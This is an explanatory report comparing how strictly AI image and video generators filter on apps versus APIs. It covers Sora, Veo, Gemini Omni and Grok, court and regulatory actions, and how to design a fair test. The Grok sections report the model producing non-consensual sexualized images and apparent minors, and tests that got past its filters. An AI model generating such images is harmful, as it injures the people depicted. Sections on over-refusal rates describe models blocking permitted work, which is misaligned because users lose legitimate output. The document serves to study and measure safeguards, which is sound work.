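The ban on uploaded faces seems to have covered invented people too. The guide includes a sample prompt in which a woman in an AI-generated picture turns around and smiles. Presumably she starts with her back to the camera because the API would have rejected a picture that showed her face.

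### The closure of Sora

OpenAI changed the rules and closed the products at different times:

| Date | App and website | API |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Real people only through cameo | Not yet open |
| 7 October 2025 | Same rule on real people | Open; real people and uploaded faces blocked |
| 23 March 2026 | Photos of people allowed with a statement of consent | Uploaded faces still rejected |
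| 26 April 2026 | Closed | Open |
| 24 September 2026 | Closed | Closed |

OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists the closing dates, and the developer guide confirms that the API shut down as planned. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March, one day after it published the app's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it.

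For the 151 days between the two closures, OpenAI offered Sora 2 only through the API. The consent feature was gone, so nobody could make a video of a real person through OpenAI unless the company had approved an exception.

OpenAI has shut down all its Sora products and offers no direct replacement for the API. Microsoft also sold access to Sora 2 and planned to end it before OpenAI's closing date. On Microsoft's forum, Alex (2026) asked the company to keep the model until that date, and a moderator replied in May that the product team was working on it. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* relayed a notice that Sora would leave Microsoft's office assistant in the second half of June. The date Microsoft's developer service dropped the model is unconfirmed.

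### Veo's settings for people

Google's Veo has the same `personGeneration` control as Imagen, but developers often can't choose its value. The table is based on Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*.

| Request | Veo 3.1 | Veo 2 (deprecated) |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | `allow_all` | `allow_all`, `allow_adult` or `dont_allow` |
| Starting picture | `allow_adult` | `allow_adult` or `dont_allow` |
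| Any request in the EU, UK, Switzerland, Middle East or North Africa | `allow_adult` | `dont_allow` (default) or `allow_adult` |

Veo 3.1 lets developers generate people of any age from a text prompt, but only adults when they supply a picture. Google doesn't explain the difference. One reason may be that an uploaded photo, unlike a text prompt, could show a real child.

Google's written rules leave no permitted person-generation value for text prompts in Europe, where Google allows only `allow_adult`, because Veo 3.1 doesn't accept that value for text. Developers may be able to omit the setting. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation*, AMIS_CAMEROON reported that a request using the value documented for the developer's region was rejected, and asked Google for approval. The reply was that no approval was necessary, because `allow_adult` works only with a reference picture.

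Google's cloud platform adds an approval step for videos of children, as it did with Imagen. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, a project must set `allow_all` and be on an allowlist. Photorealistic videos of prominent people also require a place on an allowlist. In 2025, the platform's website allowed only adults by default, and the only other option listed in Google Cloud's *Veo* was to exclude people.

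Google's guide for the Gemini API doesn't mention an allowlist, so a developer outside the restricted regions can apparently use it to request a video of a child from a text prompt without approval. The same developer needs approval on Google's cloud platform.

Google Cloud has also changed its video error codes. In the 27 August 2025 version of the table, code 63429089 meant sexual content. It now means prohibited content in videos, though Google's image guide still uses it for sexual images. The current video table also adds a category for third-party content and no longer lists personal information. Anyone comparing blocks from 2025 and 2026 by category would have to correct for these changes.

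### A paying subscriber without approval

In the forum thread *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a user described paying $19.99 a month for Google AI Pro, which includes video generation in the Gemini app, and also having a pay-as-you-go Google Cloud account. When the user tried to animate a picture through Google Cloud, the request failed with the error code for a child in an uploaded picture.

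The error came from the cloud project, which needed its own approval, though the subscriber believed Google had blocked a feature of the subscription. Gemini's customer support could not change the cloud rules, and the free level of cloud support didn't let the user file a technical request. Others in the thread had the same error, including one who had already chosen `allow_all`.

The case shows that a customer can pay for both the app and the API and find that permission on one doesn't carry over to the other. It doesn't show that the app is more lenient, because the subscriber doesn't report trying the same picture there or say whether the picture showed a child.

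Other developers have clear professional reasons for wanting an exception. In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a documentary maker asked to include children. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, a financial company wanted to make training videos that reproduced its founder's likeness from photographs. The founder's consent doesn't help if Google can't verify it. An app can avoid this problem by letting the founder create and control a digital likeness, as Google now does.

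### Omni in the Gemini app and Flow

Google introduced Gemini Omni on 19 May 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google's newest Gemini Omni model can turn real videos into surreal fever* (2026). Paying subscribers got it in the Gemini app and in Flow, Google's video-making tool. Omni replaces Veo in the app, but developers can still use Veo through Google's APIs, so comparing the app with Veo's API now means comparing different models.

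Google's *Gemini Omni*, the product page for the app, describes an "avatar", a digital version of the user that looks and sounds like them. Only that user can make videos with it. This is stricter than Sora's cameo, which people could let others use. The financial company's founder could make the training videos in the app himself, but couldn't let an employee make them with his avatar.

Users can also upload their own photos instead of using an avatar. The page doesn't mention a statement of consent like the one OpenAI required for photos of other people. Google limits Omni in the app to adult users, but that doesn't settle whether a parent may animate a picture of their child. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced avatars without giving separate likeness rules for the Gemini app and Flow.

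Google's cloud rules on children require a setting and an approval. The app's product page has no equivalent rule, but the app may have a fixed filter for children, so it is unclear how Google's strictness differs between the two.

### Voices and first frames

Google warns developers that Veo 3.1 sometimes blocks a video because of a problem with its audio, in which case they aren't charged. A clip of the battlefield could therefore be blocked for the screams on its soundtrack even if every frame passed the filters.

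Voices also raise the consent problem. OpenAI checked transcripts of the speech in Sora videos for violations, but while a transcript can reveal a threat, it can't show whose voice the video imitates. Sora's characters feature addressed this by covering a person's voice as well as their appearance, and Google's avatars do the same. When Omni launched, Google held back speech editing for existing videos, even in its consumer products, while it worked out how to offer it responsibly.

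A subscriber can use their own voice in the app through an avatar, but a developer can't send a recording of that voice to the Omni API. According to Vercel, which resells access to AI models, the API generates sound but doesn't accept audio references or edit voices. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* also lists audio as unsupported, presumably meaning recordings sent to or returned by the model separately from a video.

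When a user supplies a picture as a video's first frame, a filter can block it even if the same company's image model produced it. In *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a developer reports that Veo blocked family scenes Gemini had drawn for an advertisement, on both the Gemini API and the cloud platform. Removing every mention of children from the prompt didn't help, because the picture still triggered the filter. Text prompts without a picture worked, but produced different characters in every shot.

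That report fits Google's documented rule that starting pictures may show only adults. OpenAI's API rejected all uploaded faces, while Veo accepts those of adults. ndurner's *Google Veo 3.1* also notes this difference. A text-only test would miss this part of the difference between surfaces, because a surface can handle a text prompt normally and still be useless to someone who needs the same actor in every scene.

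### Error rates for Sora 2

OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 reports scores for its safety filters, but doesn't compare the app with the API. OpenAI ran thousands of prompts designed to break its rules through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then tested how well the filters classified the results. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates.

| Category | Violating videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
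|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

For sexual content, OpenAI's filters missed a smaller share of violations and blocked a smaller share of harmless videos when the video used someone's likeness. A stricter threshold alone can't explain this, because it would block more harmless videos. The extra classifiers for real people may have helped, or the test cases may have been easier to judge. OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples in each category.

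The API wasn't open when OpenAI published these figures, and the card doesn't specify whether the test used the thresholds for adults or for teenagers. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* doesn't compare surfaces either. Google promised in the card that evaluations of Omni's capabilities, such as generating and editing video, would follow once the model reached developers.

Nobody can now run the missing comparison between the app and the API on Sora 2, because both have closed. Omni 1.1 Flash is a better candidate, because Google offers it under the same version name in the Gemini app and to developers.

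## Grok's image generator on X, in its own app and in the API

For weeks, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress strangers in photos on the social network X. In January 2026, the company tightened moderation on X, but Grok's own website and app went on producing much more explicit pictures. Outsiders could count the pictures on X because Grok posted them publicly, but they can't count those made with ChatGPT or the Gemini app. xAI, which belongs to the same group as X, now calls itself SpaceXAI.

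### Spicy mode and public replies

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy" mode on Grok's website for adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Users had to opt in, so the default did not change. xAI gave this choice to end users, whereas OpenAI and Google mostly leave such choices to developers.

On X, people could ask for a picture by mentioning @grok in a reply, and Grok replied publicly, often under a post by the person in the photo. Requests to undress people grew throughout December, and AI Forensics found that users didn't need any tricks to get past the safeguards. Around 29 December, xAI added a feature that let users edit any picture they saw on X.

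PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) uses a court judgment to list what xAI changed afterwards. xAI's lawyers claimed that the company added filters on 4 and 20 January.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 January | Input filters against sexualized content involving minors | Grok's tab inside X; grok.com |
| 9 January | Image generation and editing for paying subscribers only | @grok account on X |
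| 14 January | Block on edits that show real people in revealing clothing | @grok account on X |
| 20 January | Stronger safeguards against nude images and edits of existing pictures | Grok's tab inside X; grok.com |

The court record is less clear about whether the January filters also covered the separate Grok app for phones.

The limit of 9 January applied to accounts, regardless of what the picture showed. The A.V. Club's *X limits sexualized AI deepfakes to paying customers* (2026) reported that Grok gave the same message about subscriptions to everyone who asked for an edit, sexual or not. The limit would have stopped a publisher without a subscription from using @grok to make the battlefield illustration, but subscribers could still ask it to undress someone.

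The restrictions of 14 January depended on content. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reports that X blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including those who paid. It also blocked the creation of images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only in countries where such images are illegal.

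X claimed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, unwanted sexual content and child sexual exploitation. Because its stated rule on nudity was about consent, it didn't rule out nude pictures of invented adults, and spicy mode openly offered adult content. As with Sora, a filter can't be used to determine from a picture whether the person in it has agreed.

### 20,000 pictures from one week

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports AI Forensics' first measurement. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the @grok account had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. About 8,500 users had requested them. He also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok and sorted them with a language model. At least a quarter asked for an image.

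A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, classified the images. It judged whether a picture showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they were in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognizable public figure. The main results were:

| Finding | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Showed a person | 94% |
| Showed someone in minimal attire | 53% |
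| Showed a public figure | 6% |
| Showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any clothing | 2% |

Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. Among people who appeared to be 18 or younger, a manual review found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. These were only 0.15% of the sample, but every company in this comparison treats protection against such content as fixed. The sample also contained Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda, so the weakness wasn't confined to sexual content.

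"Minimal attire" describes clothing and doesn't mean that a picture broke a rule. The category would include an advertisement for swimwear, or the bikini picture of himself that Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared on 31 December. The classifier couldn't determine whether the person had consented. The posts suggest that many hadn't, because 95.3% of the mentions of @grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok hadn't written the original post. But these figures cover all mentions of @grok, including ordinary questions, so they don't show what share of the images were non-consensual.

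Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got shares that matched the automated ones. With 100 images, a share of about 55% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the check supports "about half" better than 53%. All the images he collected came from one unusual week, and the new editing feature arrived in the middle of it. He doesn't claim that the results apply beyond those images.

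The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), another nonprofit, sampled 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. PPC Land reports that the CCDH classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. The higher share may reflect the later dates or a different definition. The CCDH multiplied this share by the estimated 4.6 million images that Grok posted during those eleven days, and so estimated that about 3 million were sexualized.

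The CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images that appeared to show minors is based on 101 images in its sample. Even if the sample was random and the total number of images was exact, chance alone would give a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the images counted may not all meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

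The order of magnitude is still hard to dispute. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a count, to which the New York Times contributed, of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to a press analysis in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

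### Why the share on X fell

On 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found that fewer than 10% of @grok's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about 50% two weeks earlier. It concluded that X had put some safeguards in place.

AI Forensics doesn't give the size of the second sample, but even 100 randomly chosen images would be enough to tell 10% from 53%. The cause of the fall is less clear. X announced its block on revealing edits on 14 January (AI Forensics dates the announcement to the 15th), when the measurement was nearly over. X may have switched on the filter before announcing it, but there are at least two other possible causes.

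Limiting image generation to paying subscribers could have reduced the share of images showing minimal attire. Verified users generated 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images and 65% of everyone else's had shown minimal attire all along, the overall share would have fallen from 53% to 10% without any change to the filters. Such a large difference between the two groups seems unlikely. A smaller one could still account for part of the fall, but AI Forensics doesn't break down the earlier images by type of account.

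The other possible cause is that people changed what they asked for. By 13 January, governments had opened investigations, and Musk had warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Both may have deterred some users. The share of pictures posted can't distinguish a stricter filter from fewer requests, because it doesn't include the requests that Grok refused.

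A falling share also understates the improvement if the total number of images fell. Suppose verified users kept generating images at the same rate and everyone else stopped. For every 100 images before the limit, there would be 22 after it, and about 2 of those would show minimal attire, down from 53. AI Forensics doesn't report the total, so this is only an illustration.

### More explicit pictures outside X

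AI Forensics and Wired reported on 7 January that people were using Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, to make material far more explicit than @grok's pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some of the material appeared to show minors, and AI Forensics reported it to the French authorities. In its summary of the update, also titled *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics says that the more explicit images came from Grok's website and app, and that it was still finding synthetic media of apparent minors on 19 January.

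This evidence differs in kind from the figures for X. AI Forensics doesn't explain how it selected the 2,000 conversations. It notes elsewhere in the brief that chatbots' "share" features can make conversations publicly accessible, and if it found these conversations that way, they may not resemble ordinary use of the app. The results show what Grok Imagine could produce in January, but not how often it did so or whether the rate changed while X was tightening its rules.

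There are therefore no comparable figures for X and the app. The claim that X was stricter rests on the kind of picture each surface would produce, which was mostly bikinis and underwear on X, compared with full nudity and sex on the other surfaces. Some of that difference was deliberate, since spicy mode existed to produce adult content. Pictures of real people who hadn't agreed to appear are harder to explain as deliberate, because X's own statement ruled them out.

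It is also uncertain whether @grok and Grok Imagine ran the same weights. AI Forensics compares the two services but doesn't identify the model behind either. If xAI used different models, training rather than filters could explain some of the difference between the services.

### Tests after the restrictions

Journalists kept testing the new rules. On 16 January, two days after X's announcement, the Guardian reported that it had used publicly available photos to make short videos that stripped real women down to bikinis, and had posted them on X without any apparent moderation. X's announcement concerned images edited by the @grok account, so the result doesn't prove that this block had failed, but it does show that stricter generation on X is of limited use if people can post clips there that the block doesn't cover.

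Reuters tested Grok with requests that explicitly said the subject did not consent, and Grok still produced sexualized images, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This tests X's rule more directly than counting bikini images, because the requests stated the lack of consent and a text filter could have caught them.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described sexualized fakes of celebrities that were still online. This shows a failure to remove old pictures, but it doesn't show that Grok would still have generated them in June. One example was a Grok Imagine video that somebody had shared on X, another case of material crossing from one surface to the other.

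The best-documented test came from Offlimits, a Dutch organization that combats online sexual abuse. In March, lawyers for xAI and X categorically denied that Grok could still produce non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material, whether through its tab in X, the @grok account or grok.com. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits used Grok to generate a sexualized video from a photo of a real person. It later wrote to the companies that this worked with both free and paid accounts and that Grok never checked for consent. If so, the subscription limit X had introduced two months earlier didn't apply to every way of using Grok.

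The companies' lawyers admitted in court that they hadn't tested prompts that specified an age under 18, because such a test would be illegal. The court considered this inconsistent with their claim that Grok couldn't generate child sexual abuse material.

None of these tests measures how often the filters fail. A single successful request disproves a categorical denial, which was enough for the court, but the filters could still block nearly all such requests.

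### What xAI tells developers

xAI also sells its image model through an API, and nothing in the evidence so far applies to it. AI Forensics and the CCDH counted pictures on X, and Offlimits used ordinary Grok accounts. The app's spicy mode doesn't show that the API permits nudity, and X's block on revealing edits doesn't show that the API has the same block.

xAI's image generation guide for developers, last updated on 13 November 2026, lists options for the number of pictures, their shape, resolution and quality, and how the API delivers them. Unlike OpenAI and Google, xAI lists no option there for the level of moderation, so a developer who follows the guide gets whatever moderation the company applies.

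xAI does filter images made through the API, and its software kit for developers returns a value called `respect_moderation`, which indicates whether the generated picture passed. The guide mentions no score, category or stage, so if the publisher's battlefield image failed, the publisher would know that moderation had filtered it but not whether the problem was the blood, the wounded soldiers or something else. OpenAI would at least name a broad category such as violence.

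The guide describes `respect_moderation` only for finished pictures and doesn't explain what happens when a filter rejects a prompt. Developers who submit a job and collect the result later may receive the status `failed` with an error code and a message, but the guide doesn't link these to moderation. Anyone counting blocked requests would have to record failed calls as well as pictures that didn't pass moderation, and separate direct calls from calls through xAI's image tool, where Grok might decline in a text reply.

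Developers can also reach the model through other companies, such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image* lists it as `grok-imagine-image`, without the version number in xAI's current guide. A test through Cloudflare might therefore involve an older model than a test through xAI, and it wouldn't necessarily show how xAI's API behaves.

### European law and the line between X and Grok

Regulators had more power over X than over Grok's separate website and app. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. According to the statement quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it submitted a risk report before introducing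 them. X had been fined €120 million the previous month for other violations, such as deceptive design.

AI Forensics wrote in January that the DSA didn't cover Grok's own website and apps. It warned of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company removes a feature only where the law applies. The events on X are consistent with this, but they don't establish the company's motive.

Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that, because of their legal and technical links to X, each is either part of X's service or a "related system" that X has to include in its risk assessment. X had published three annual risk reports by December 2026, and none mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission accepts her reading, X would have to account for risks from Grok's other variants even if the DSA doesn't regulate them as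 platforms in their own right.

She still described the Commission's investigation as unfinished on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. X must preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 under an order that the Commission extended in January.

### Britain, where the app changed too

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January but couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. In October, Ofcom (2026) reported that it had gathered its evidence on X and would now decide whether the company had complied with its duties. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before a final decision.

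Even so, the company changed the standalone service after contact with Ofcom. Ofcom says that the company introduced restrictions around the time the investigation opened, to stop people from using the service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. The company later barred people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the service's image generator, in the app or through links.

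The company tightened restrictions on a surface that Ofcom couldn't investigate for creating such images, which is evidence against a simple version of the arbitrage argument. It may have expected Parliament to close the gap, or wanted to avoid worse publicity. But AI Forensics found that Grok could still generate sexualized images of individuals on 20 January, so the January restriction may have applied only in Britain or worked imperfectly.

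The later British rule also covers pornographic images of invented adults, so it applies even where no real person's consent is at issue. An adult in London can therefore generate fewer kinds of images with the Grok app than an adult in a country without such a rule, so a test of the app has to record the tester's location.

### The Dutch order

On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in Offlimits' favor. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, describes this as the first time a European court had issued a binding order against an AI image generator over sexualized pictures of people who hadn't consented. The court reached the separate surfaces by addressing the companies behind them:

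| Company | Order |
|---|---|
| X.AI, which makes Grok | Stop generating and distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and stop making or distributing child sexual abuse material there |
| X Corp, the American company | Don't offer Grok on X while Grok violates the ban on undressing |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe | Don't offer Grok on X while Grok violates either ban |

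The order to X.AI applies to Grok wherever people use it, so the company could not have complied by moving a banned function from X to the app. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 per day of violation, up to €10 million. The ban includes partial undressing, according to the wording quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies lost because they couldn't show that their safeguards were effective, and Offlimits' screenshots gave the court reason to doubt that they were. The companies' lawyers had argued that some users will always find a way around safeguards. The court held that the companies must prevent unlawful pictures even though users write the prompts. This was a preliminary ruling in summary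 proceedings, not a final finding of liability.

The British restriction on pornography depends on where the user is, which Grok can estimate from an internet address. The Dutch order depends on where the person in the picture lives, which Grok has no obvious way to determine. Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that Grok can't offer the function anywhere in the world. But Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that Offlimits had asked for a worldwide ban, which the judge refused. Offlimits may still be right in practice, because a company that can't identify Dutch residents can be sure of complying only if it blocks such pictures of everyone.

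### Blocks, lawsuits and the question of who is responsible

Other governments acted faster and less selectively. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, even for harmless requests. India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January.

xAI challenged the constitutionality of Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, the first such ban in the United States. A federal judge left the ban in force while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

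xAI has also tried to hold users responsible. Its terms for Grok make users responsible for what they generate, and in July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was at the same time defending itself against lawsuits that argued the opposite, that the company is responsible for what Grok produces. The Amsterdam court had already rejected the idea that responsibility rests with the user alone, at least for orders to stop. The rulings and investigations described here concern Grok as the public uses it, and leave open how a court would divide responsibility when a developer's product sends the request through the API.

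## How to measure a difference between two surfaces

A single picture can't show which of two surfaces is stricter, although a single video was enough to undermine xAI's claim that Grok could no longer undress real people. Suppose an app and an API each block the publisher's battlefield prompt 40% of the time, and every attempt is independent. Someone who tries the prompt once on each will get a picture from one and a refusal from the other 48% of the time, even though the two surfaces block it equally often. Only the app blocks it in 24% of cases (0.4 × 0.6), and only the API does in another 24%.

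If 1,000 developers made this comparison, about 240 would find the API stricter and might say so on a forum, as the developers in *API Issue* and *Vertex API image safety might be bugged* did. Repetition makes chance a less likely explanation. With the same 40% block rate, the probability that one surface blocks all five attempts and the other blocks none is about 1 in 630. But repetition cannot rule out that the app and the API were running different models.

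### The products as sold, or the filters alone

A test meant to help someone choose between ChatGPT and a product built on the API should measure how often each delivers the requested picture. It should leave the chat model, prompt rewriting and default settings as they are, because customers get them too.

To find out whether a company sets stricter filters in its app than in its API, a different test is needed. Both surfaces would need to use the same model and final prompt, and ideally both output filters would check the same image. Outsiders can rarely arrange this, but OpenAI could do it by repeating its April 2026 test of the prompt and image filters with each surface's settings.

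The closest an outsider has come to measuring this difference is comparing an API with a model running on the researchers' own computers. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested picture editing with 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe. They combined each picture with nine instructions. Some were neutral, such as a request for better quality, some asked the model to obscure sensitive content, and some asked it to make the content more harmful. They sent all 5,940 combinations to the APIs of Google (`gemini-2.5-flash-image`), OpenAI (`gpt-image-1-mini`) and the Chinese company Alibaba, whose model Qwen Image Edit is also available for download.

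The table shows the share of requests that each API blocked:

| Picture | Instruction | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Obscure content | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Make more harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Obscure content | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Make more harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

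The downloaded Qwen model blocked nothing, while Alibaba's API blocked 6.8% of all requests. If the API runs the same weights, the difference presumably comes from what Alibaba has added around the model. The API returned only an unexplained "404" error for these requests, but the errors were seven times as common with unsafe pictures, which ordinary technical faults wouldn't explain.

In Yang and colleagues' data, Alibaba's block rate for unsafe pictures hardly changes with the instruction. This suggests that Alibaba filters pictures, rather than applying a basic text filter as they suggest. At Google and OpenAI, the instruction affects blocking much more than the picture does.

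### What a fair test holds constant

| Condition | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|
| Model version | Use the API model that the app uses that day, and record both names |
| Date | Send each prompt to both surfaces at nearly the same time |
| Region | Use the same country and network |
| Account type and age | Use adult accounts on one subscription plan, and test teenagers' accounts separately |
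| Uploaded pictures | Upload the same file to both surfaces, or nothing to either |
| Conversation history | Start a new chat for every prompt, with memory and personalization off |
| Prompt rewriting | Leave it on to compare products; turn it off or record the new text to compare filters |
| Safety settings | Use the API's default, and treat every other setting as a separate surface |

The rules can vary by region and account, as with Grok's ban on pornographic images in Britain and Google's extra filters for younger users. An API usually has no equivalent of a teenager's account, so testers have to specify which kind of app user they are comparing with the API.

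If two surfaces use different models, the difference in their output is easy to mistake for the effect of a filter. hobfarm's blog post *Same Model, Different Surface* describes sending one prompt to Grok's website and its API in April 2026 and getting two completely different pictures. Prompt rewriting and safety filtering seemed possible explanations. Two days later, after xAI had added a choice between speed and quality on the website, the blogger concluded that the website had been using another model. One pair of pictures on a personal blog is weak evidence about Grok, but the mistake would be just as easy to make in a larger test.

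Which surface behaves worse can depend on the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of text chatbots, rated harmful and helpful behavior in conversations. With ChatGPT-4o, the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior as the app. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the app was worse.

The date of each test matters because companies update apps without notice. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), also about text chatbots, scored how far Grok endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In an earlier round of testing, the website's score settled at 71. By February 2026, 13 of 15 runs on the website scored zero, while the API's score was still 75. A researcher who compared the website's earlier score with the API's February score would have found almost no difference.

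An uploaded picture can raise the refusal rate even if it is blank. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports a test of chat models with 100 harmless prompts that sounded toxic. Attaching a blank picture raised refusals by OpenAI's `gpt-4o-mini` from 12% to 46%. Refusals by `gemini-2.5-flash` went from 16% to 13%, so the effect depends on the model. These models answered in text, but an image generator that passes prompts through a chat model first could react the same way.

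Rewriting prompts can have an even larger effect. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword harmless prompts that touched on illegal activities. ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the new prompts kept their original meaning. If an app rewrites prompts and the API doesn't, the app may therefore refuse less only because it often draws something the user didn't request.

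A refusal also needs the same definition on both surfaces. The most reliable measure is whether an image was returned, with timeouts and rate limits recorded separately.

### A paired test with 400 prompts

Suppose the publisher sends each of 400 prompts for history illustrations once to an app and once to an API, under the conditions in the table. All numbers in this example are invented.

| | App delivers | App blocks |
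|---|---|---|
| **API delivers** | 298 | 12 |
| **API blocks** | 30 | 60 |

The API blocked 90 prompts (22.5%) and the app blocked 72 (18%), a difference of 4.5 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain such a difference. It uses only the 42 prompts that had different outcomes on the two surfaces, of which the API alone blocked 30 and the app alone blocked 12. The other 358 prompts had the same outcome on both surfaces, so they don't contribute to the difference.

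If the surfaces were equally strict overall, each of those 42 prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact, two-sided version of the test calculates how often 42 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 12, in either direction. This probability is the p-value, here about 0.008, or roughly 1 in 125, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the split.

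An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.4 to 7.6 percentage points, so the API might be only slightly stricter. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference or identify its cause. It would be just as low if the API were stricter because it was running an older model.

Pairing matters because some prompts are much riskier than others. A standard test for separate samples, using only the two totals of 90 and 72 blocks out of 400, would give a p-value of about 0.11, which most researchers wouldn't count as evidence of a difference. The paired test compares each prompt's results on the two surfaces, which removes the variation between prompts as different as a quiet village scene and a massacre.

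A small test can show a statistically significant difference only if at least six prompts have different outcomes on the two surfaces. With five, even if all of them differ in the same direction, the p-value is 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Repeating each prompt gives a better estimate of how often each surface blocks it, but 40 prompts run ten times are not the same as 400 different prompts. If one of the 40 contains a word that only the API blocks, that prompt will produce ten differences with a single cause. The publisher should average the runs for each prompt before comparing the surfaces.

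### Allowed and disallowed prompts

The example so far counts over-refusals and justified blocks together. Suppose that 200 of the 400 prompts are allowed and 200 are forbidden. If the 30 prompts that only the API blocks are all forbidden, and the 12 that only the app blocks are all allowed, the API is more accurate on both groups. If the 30 are all allowed and the 12 are all forbidden, it is less accurate on both. The totals and the p-value are the same in either case.

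Opposite differences can also cancel out. If the API alone blocks 20 allowed prompts and the app alone blocks 20 forbidden ones, the overall difference in blocked prompts is zero, even though the app handles both groups better. The two groups therefore need separate tables and tests.

Someone has to sort the prompts before seeing the results, and some won't clearly belong to either group. Yang and colleagues considered it desirable to block requests to improve the quality of an unsafe picture, but acknowledged that this is debatable. The publisher, for example, might well want to restore a gruesome 19th-century battle painting.

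A forbidden prompt may still produce a harmless picture, which isn't a failure. A good test therefore distinguishes between a block, a harmless picture and a violating picture, as OpenAI does in its September 2026 card for Images 2.5.

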